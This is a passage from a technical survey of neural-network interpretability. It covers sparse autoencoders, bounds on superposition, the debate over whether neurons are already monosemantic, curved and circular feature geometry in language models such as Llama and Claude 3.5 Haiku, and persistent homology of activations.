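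Because the encoder and decoder have separate weights, every latent has two vectors, and researchers were unsure which was the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing between measuring a feature, which the encoder's probe vectors do, and representing it, which the decoder's representation vectors do. They also prove that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular while the readings stay accurate, provided the vectors are long enough.

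SAEs grew quickly. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained them on small language models, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 latents. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 of the Claude SAEs' latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never became active in a test sample. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

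Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the image model in which researchers had first described polysemantic neurons in detail. The SAEs found curve detectors that were missing from the set visible in single neurons, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. But interpretable latents are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also do well on common summary scores, so some of the structure may come from the text itself. An SAE can also split a single structure into separate latents. For example, seven latents, one for each day, could reconstruct the weekday circle exactly without encoding the order of the days.

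An SAE describes what a layer contains, and circuit researchers also want to know how a layer computes it. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders for this purpose. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖vⱼ‖

Each latent now represents a computational step that reads one direction and writes another. The direct connection between two latents is the dot product of the earlier one's output vector and the later one's input vector, so it does not depend on the prompt. The following year, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which each latent reads at one layer and can write to all later ones. Anthropic's researchers used the transcoder to trace how the model planned rhymes and answered simple factual questions.

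### How many dimensions the features need

The toy models handle a few features in a few dimensions. Garg and colleagues asked how many features superposition can fit into a given number of dimensions. They write an activation as x = Az, where z lists the strengths of m features, each between −1 and 1, and at most k are nonzero. The decoder must recover every strength to within ε, whichever features are present. If any decoder is allowed, the theorem from 2006 answers the question. But that theorem's decoder minimises an ℓ₁ norm, while a neuron in the next layer takes a dot product, so Garg and colleagues also considered decoders with just one probe vector per feature, the columns of a matrix B.

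In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, nonlinear decoding found the right answer. Linear decoding would need BᵀA to be close to the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank three, but BᵀA has rank at most two.

For k = 10 and m = 1,000,000, with natural logarithms and every constant factor left out, the formulas give:

| Decoder | Order of d | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 |
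| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,380 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |

The number of dimensions that linear decoding needs therefore grows almost as fast as k². In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

To prove that k² log m is enough, Garg and colleagues choose A at random, setting each entry to 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and use each representation vector as its own probe. Every vector then has length one. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, so by Hoeffding's inequality its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of vectors, so once d is above 4 log(m)/μ², some choice of signs keeps every pair's dot product between −μ and μ. When the decoder reads one feature, each other feature present adds an error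 of at most μ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error within ε, and the threshold for d becomes 4k² log(m)/ε².

The lower bound must hold for every possible A and B. Entry (i, j) of the matrix BᵀA is how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j, so the diagonal entries must be close to 1. The matrix has rank at most d. Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some probe must respond to a feature other than its own with strength above ε/k. The same argument works within any group of m/(4k + 1) features, because their part of the matrix also has rank at most d.

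Consider a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two that interfere this strongly. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then guarantees enough lines that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input containing exactly k of the features behind those same-sign responses produces an error above ε, so d dimensions were not enough.

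Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the order of the lower bound when features are either present or absent. An SAE encoder has this form, so it could not reliably detect every feature in a network that packed them as densely as compressed sensing permits.

The missing constants matter in practice. For ε = 0.5, the bare formula gives 1,380 dimensions, but the random construction needs about 22,000 to guarantee success. That guarantee covers even the worst combination of features, though, and a network that only has to do well on ordinary text can tolerate rare failures. With random directions in 1,380 dimensions, ten features picked at random typically disturb a reading by about 0.09, while the ten with the largest overlaps would disturb it by about 1.2, which is more than the signal.

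### The case that real neurons were clean all along

The theorems show that superposition is possible, and the toy models show that training produces it when features are sparse and the layer is too narrow to give each one its own dimension. Whether superposition causes the polysemantic neurons in real networks is a separate question, which the existence of those neurons doesn't settle. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to get polysemanticity without superposition: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, nonlinear representations, and compositional codes that have no separate features. The simplest example has two features with representation vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the vectors are perpendicular and two dimensions are enough for two features.

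In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now treats that neuron as having a single function. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a press account by 高 (2026), explains that the neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and jets of water as well as cars, and that round objects push its activation in the opposite direction.

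*Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there in superposition, later neurons would have to recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. As 高 recounts, ablations and gradient tracing suggested that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that their output feeds both the dog and the car circuits. The older tools produced images that maximised a neuron's activation, but InceptionV1's training data contained so many dogs that these images tended to show dogs whether or not the neuron specifically detected them.

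The essay also reports new experiments. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata added later architectural improvements while keeping the model size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible, though smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In the most direct test, according to 高, Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network uses superposition when it has too few neurons, these ten should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, each remained interpretable but covered more, and one replaced ten separate curve detectors.

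This is good evidence against the idea that networks start mixing unrelated things whenever they run out of space. It is less clearly evidence against the toy models, in which features that are often present get dropped instead of packed together, and strongly correlated features can merge into one direction. Neighbouring curve detectors are correlated, so the toy models would roughly predict a merger.

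Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron's responses were arbitrary.

### What the audit counted and how others replied

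For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit examines neuron poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

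The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, whether activations are ranked by percentile or by their fraction of the maximum, and which things are similar enough to count as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic activates strongly on the ship and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Counting poles also gives a higher percentage than counting neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and those two jobs might still be unrelated.

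Predicting a neuron's behaviour from its description is a stricter test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy contrast, since even a vague description like "sport" would rule out most random text. Simulating activations token by token was harder. In the neurons' high-activation range, the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. The group also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but the group calls some "genuinely polysemantic".

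Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised MLPs. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Ranking all the active neurons in the Qwen model together, including those in an always-on expert that the original test left alone, raised the required share from about 8% to 12%. Explaining a single token can therefore involve a great many neurons even when they are a small share of the total. The reply did not test the 90% figure,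 which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a labelling study.

Other recent work gives Cammarata partial support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but this test would miss a neuron that adds unrelated concepts on different occasions. Making the model get a fact wrong also usually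 required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

The essay's verdict on SAEs is more contested. It reports Cammarata's finding that SAE latents respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that SAEs create some of the mess they were supposed to remove. That suggestion fits poorly with Gorton's finding, in which SAEs revealed extra curve detectors in the same model that Cammarata reexamined.

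Some researchers doubt how much follows from the findings, even if they hold. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire results but notes that the field set out to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

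A transformer could have superposition elsewhere even if each of its neurons represented only one feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has much more need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Even then, researchers who want to read the stream directly would need to find its directions, because its coordinates are arbitrary.

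## Geometry: curved representations, distance and rotation

When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, we can use linear algebra to pick out Wednesday, but no linear function returns the day's number, and adding the same vector to every point cannot move each day forward by two. Both tasks become easy if we treat the points as positions on a curve.

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat up close, such as a smooth curve or the surface of a sphere. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. Curvature measures how quickly a curve changes direction per unit of length, so it is zero for a straight line and 1/r for a circle of radius r.

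Distance along the circle is proportional to the number of days between two points. Monday is 0.90 from Tuesday and 2.69 from Thursday, which is exactly three times as far. In a straight line through the interior, the distances are 0.87 and 1.95, so Thursday seems closer than it should. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 0.22. Its direction is sensible, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is far inside the circle, where the network's activations never fall. Steering from Monday to Thursday in a straight line would therefore pass through points that don't represent any day.

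They also allow computation by rotation. In the coordinates along u and v, moving forward by m days means multiplying by the matrix

R_m = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ], with θ = 2πm/7

and x(k + m) = R_m x(k) holds for every day k. Rotation is itself a linear operation, so one weight matrix can perform it, but it needs at least two dimensions. On a one-dimensional line, a matrix can only stretch or flip.

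Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted the language model Llama-3.1-8B's activations for weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours, and found smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed gradually too. They admit the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the strict definition.

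### Adding numbers by adding angles

The matrix R_m moves every day by the same fixed amount. To answer "what day is five days after Thursday?", a network must combine two inputs, and angles make this possible. If α is the angle for the day and β the angle for the offset, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Thursday is at 154.3° and an offset of five is at 257.1°. The formulas give (0.623, 0.782), the point for Tuesday. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is equivalent to 51.4° after removing a full turn, so no separate step is needed to subtract seven. A linear map can't compute the products on the right-hand side of the formulas, but attention and MLP layers can compute or approximate them.

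In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network turned each number into sines and cosines, combined them as above, and gave each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the angle for c. The right answer scores highest, but on a single circle of 113 numbers its neighbours score 99.8% as much. The network therefore used several circles, on which the numbers go around at different speeds. For weekdays, three circles at one, two and three times the basic speed would give the right day a total score of 3 and every other day −0.5.

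In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated a simplified version of the experiment. When they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the embedding and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Removing only those directions reduced it to 3%.

### Calendar circles and base-10 sums in Llama

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that ordinary language models also have circular features. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. This suggested that a model might answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around the circle of months.

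Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different mechanism. The circle was present at the position of the word "August" throughout the layers, but the model combines the month with the offset at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18. That layer computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

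To show this, they copied the relevant part of an activation from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying from the months question into an unrelated addition made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, copying from it produced that question's correct sum 63% of the time, so many of the model's mistakes must come from the later conversion to a month.

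The sums do involve circles, but with periods that suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. A Fourier feature of period T represents a number n by the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period separates different numbers. On the circle of period 100, 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle of period 2 they are opposite each other. The numbers 4 and 14 fall on the same point of the circle of period 10, but on opposite sides of the circle of period 20.

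Feucht and colleagues traced the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into clusters, each of which reads and writes one period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. Steering along the Fourier features changed the answers as predicted, but only at ten times the features' normal size. The model does represent the calendar as a circle, but it does not use that circle to do calendar addition.

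### How Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account so far of a language model computing with a curve. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. This is easy for a person who can see the page, but the model receives only a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

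In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

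A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. They needed six components to capture 95% of their variance, and in these six dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. A linear probe can succeed on a helix because one coordinate rises steadily while the others go around, so a high R² doesn't show whether the count is also represented in other directions.

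Ten features from a dictionary of ten million also describe the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. About two are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

Six dimensions are a compromise between one and 150. Along one straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to tell apart amid noise or so spread out that the largest would require enormous activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth in a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct without requiring longer and longer vectors.

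This packing produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Suppose we want the vector for each count to be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. A graph of similarity against the distance between counts then has one narrow peak. With only a few dimensions, we can keep only the peak's largest Fourier components, and a sharp peak built from a few waves has ripples on either side. Vectors for counts somewhat further apart than neighbours therefore point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for counts even further apart are slightly similar again.

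### From counting to a line break

The model represents line width on a similar curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads called "boundary heads" compare the two curves to detect when the end of the line is near. In these heads, the matrix W_QK, which determines where a head attends, rotates one curve relative to the other so that count i aligns with width i + ε, where ε is a small offset. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline when about ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If count and width were each represented in one dimension, the attention score would be a multiple of their product, which does not peak where the two are nearly equal.

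A single boundary head can be ambiguous about how many characters remain in the line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which all the distances are well separated. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the expected next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the two representations are added, one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues predicted actual line breaks this way, using only three dimensions, with an AUROC of 0.91.

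The counting curve is also the combined output of several attention heads. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the character count, based on the number of tokens at an average of about four characters each and corrected for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the heads shift at different points, so their sum curves. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

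Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's errors, but only where the next token was a newline. Deleting a random subspace of the same size served as the comparison. In a finer test they changed the count the model perceived, replacing an activation h by

h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

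The researchers also built something like an optical illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place from which a count might restart. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the real newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only moderate effects, and nearly all of the disruptive ones came from code or were delimiters. This would have been hard to predict without knowing how the heads count.

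To use this method, researchers must first know which variable the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, because they trained one-dimensional probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They learned from the dictionary features that current count and line width were different variables. They could then average activations by a variable's value and plot the curve, but they call their result "an existence proof more than a general recipe".

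### The counting curve in open models

Few researchers can inspect Claude's weights, so replication used other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The best linear probes were weaker than in Haiku, with an R² of 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.791 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.363 for GPT-2. They worked best in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, rather than in the first two. In most models, three components explained over 93% of the variance of the averages, and the averages formed a fairly clean helix.

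GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, which suggests that the training text matters more than model size. T-Tech also found that the curves in three stronger models complete a full turn about every 155 characters. All the test lines were wrapped at 150 characters, so that interval may reflect the range of counts analyzed more than any fixed unit in the models.

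This replication was correlational and did not test the rotation by attention heads. Two other papers address some of these limitations. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that deleting the three main components of the helix in Llama-3.1-8B made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length, for instance when the model writes a sentence of exactly twelve words. They report that the circuit uses the same geometric arrangement that the earlier study found in a frontier model, and that it also operates in tasks where the model must infer the target length from context.

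### Capture, tiling and dilution

The dictionary features that led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve had also cut it into ten pieces. Bhalla and colleagues asked when an SAE represents a manifold as a unit and when it breaks one up. They model an activation as a sum

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

where mᵢ is a position on manifold i, fᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis.

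An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on it. For the weekday circle, two latents along u and v can do this if the SAE also has a constant offset of −u − v. Their strengths are then 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. An SAE can instead tile the manifold, with different latents covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the latents hardly overlap, as with one latent per weekday. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

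They first trained SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents could be active at once. They shattered the manifolds when fewer could be active and diluted them when more could.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which places these SAEs in the dilution regime. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. A researcher could not tell from any single latent that the years form a curve. Steering with one latent is also unreliable, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

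To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two latents. Latents that jointly capture a manifold have positive links. Latents that shatter it have strongly negative ones, because Monday's latent is silent whenever Tuesday's is active. Both kinds of link identify members of a group. In a small test with three manifolds and three latents for each, these links separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not.

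The procedure recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour and found a previously undescribed one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Researchers can therefore use it to find curves without choosing the variable first. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

### Training only the geometry

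If a model's circles are blurred where it makes mistakes, sharpening them might correct its answers. Todd and colleagues tried this, again with Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy over all sums up to 96 was 36.3%.

They attached a small trainable adapter to the MLP in layer 4 and never told the model whether its answers were right. Their loss applied only to the activations at layer 18, in the planes where probes read the input month and the offset with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For each value v, they computed the average position μ̂_v in a plane and pulled it towards a target μ_v on a perfect circle:

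L = mean over v of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖²/r₀² + λ · L_spread

Here r₀ is the original radius of the averages, and the second term controls how widely individual prompts scatter around their average. The training questions had sums of at most 24.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Training on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Training on the circles only | 73.3% |
| Same training in random planes | 28.4% |
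| Same training with shuffled targets | 10.2% |
| Original with the sharpened circles patched in | 37.3% |
| Original with the 16 most-changed directions patched in | 68.9% |

Training on the circles worked about as well as training on the answers. The small lead is not meaningful because both figures come from the best of many configurations. When Todd and colleagues chose configurations using a separate range of sums, both methods averaged 62.8%. The exact shape mattered. Using the model's own irregular averages as targets instead of perfect circles gave 61.9%, and spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%.

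The patching result is harder to explain. Todd and colleagues inserted the trained model's sharpened coordinates into the original model, within the same planes. If blurred circles directly caused the mistakes, this should have corrected many of them, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point. They recovered most of the improvement by patching the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. These directions mainly encoded the sum, which the training had never targeted. Even inserting just the average activation for each sum along these directions raised the original model's accuracy to 60.5%.

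The training loss therefore seems to have worked indirectly. The adapter is in layer 4, and a change there that gives layer 18 cleaner circles for the month and the offset can also help the model add them correctly. The circles alone may have had so little effect because the sum was already present where Todd and colleagues patched. Feucht and colleagues had found that the model uses the separate inputs much less once layer 18 has combined them. Another possible reason is that the planes come from probes, and a direction that is good for reading a quantity is not necessarily the one that changes it.

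Either explanation would leave the circles useful as a training target, but neither would support the stronger claim that the sharpened circles themselves made the answers correct. The line-break task gave similar results. Training only the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. Patching in the sharpened helix reduced it only to 12.9.

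### Random baselines and correlated data

A shape in activation space is weak evidence if meaningless data produce it too. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues examined Park and colleagues' report that related concepts form perpendicular directions and polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as a triangle or tetrahedron). They found the same structures for random sets of unrelated concepts, as Ma and Wolfinger (2026) recount in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. This is expected, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

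The objection is much weaker against ordered circles. Ignoring rotations and reflections, seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, so random points would have a one in 360 chance of putting the weekdays in the right order. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

Correlations in the training text are a more serious rival explanation. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a large set of Wikipedia articles. January appears with February and December more often than with August. They applied PCA to the records for the names of the twelve months, without any neural network, and the months formed a circle. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components are sines and cosines of the month's position, so we should expect a circle.

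Prieto and colleagues then trained a small autoencoder to compress the word records, and it arranged the months in the same circle. When they gave it more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. A circle of months in a language model may therefore be a compact way to store words that occur together, and play no role in calendar arithmetic. That fits well with Llama adding months as decimal numbers.

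The same explanation fails for modular addition. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so no number appears with another more often than chance. The network forms circles anyway because it needs the sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues found something similar in a network that had learned the relative positions of American cities. It developed a map of the country even though its training pairs contained no such correlations. When they removed the map's coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 22%.

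A correlation in the data can explain where a shape came from without showing whether the network uses it. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its neighbours and repelling all the others, and the points settled into a curve with the same ripples as Haiku's counting curve. The ripples alone would be poor evidence that Haiku computes anything with its curve. The better evidence is that replacing one count with another within the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

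## Topology: connected pieces, loops and holes

The length and curvature of a curve in activation space change if we stretch the space. Topology studies the properties that stay the same under any stretching or bending. Two shapes have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them. A homeomorphism is a continuous map that pairs each point of one shape with exactly one point of the other and has a continuous inverse. The weekday circle is homeomorphic to an ellipse and to a tangled loop of string, but not to a line segment, because turning one into the other would mean cutting the circle or gluing the segment's ends together.

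Betti numbers summarise a shape's topology by counting its connected pieces (β₀), independent loops (β₁) and enclosed voids (β₂). A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1). The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), with one loop around the hole and another around the tube. Homeomorphic shapes always have the same Betti numbers, but so do some shapes that are not homeomorphic.

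### From seven points to a loop

A researcher has only a finite set of activations, and seven separate points have β₀ = 7 whatever shape they came from. Persistent homology therefore joins points within a distance ε of each other and records which connected pieces, loops and holes appear and disappear as ε grows. The usual construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, draws a line between any two points at most ε apart and fills in each triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional simplex once all its edges are present.

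On the weekday circle, neighbouring days are 0.868 apart, days two apart are at distance 1.564, and days three apart are at distance 1.950.

| Distance ε | What happens | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | No points join | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 | Neighbouring days join in a ring | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 | Seven triangles form a closed band | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 | Every pair joins and the loop fills in | 1 | 0 |

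The result is a barcode, in which each piece or loop has a bar running from the distance where it appears to the distance where it disappears. The loop's bar runs from 0.868 to 1.950. Researchers usually take long bars as evidence of a real shape and short ones as noise. If the network instead gave each day its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, every pair would be 1.414 apart, so all the points would join at once and no loop would appear. Persistent homology can therefore distinguish a circle from seven unrelated features without knowing the directions u and v. But it doesn't use the labels, so all 360 orders of the days around the circle give the same barcode.

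### Classes that no deformation can separate

The last layer of a classifier separates classes with a flat boundary, so the earlier layers have to arrange the data to make that possible. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) describes a case where they cannot. One class is a disc of radius 1/3, and the other is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1.

Suppose one class is a disc, the other is a ring around it, and every layer has two neurons and computes tanh(Wx + b). If W is invertible, the layer is a homeomorphism, because multiplying by W, adding b and applying tanh all have continuous inverses. The ring therefore still surrounds the disc, and no straight line can separate them. If W is not invertible, it collapses the plane onto a line or a point, where the two classes overlap. Adding more layers doesn't help, but adding a third neuron to a layer does, because the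 network can then lift the disc out of the ring's plane. The topology rules out perfect accuracy with two neurons per layer, but in Olah's experiment a network with two hidden neurons still classified about 80% of points correctly.

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, measured what trained networks do to the topology of each class. They built three data sets with known Betti numbers:

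| Data set | Class a | Class b | Betti numbers of a | Betti numbers of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs | A large disc with nine holes, where the discs sit | (9, 0) | (1, 9) |
| D-II | Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked with one from class a | (9, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0) |
| D-III | Nine hollow spheres | A larger sphere around each and a ball inside each | (9, 0, 9) | (18, 0, 9) |

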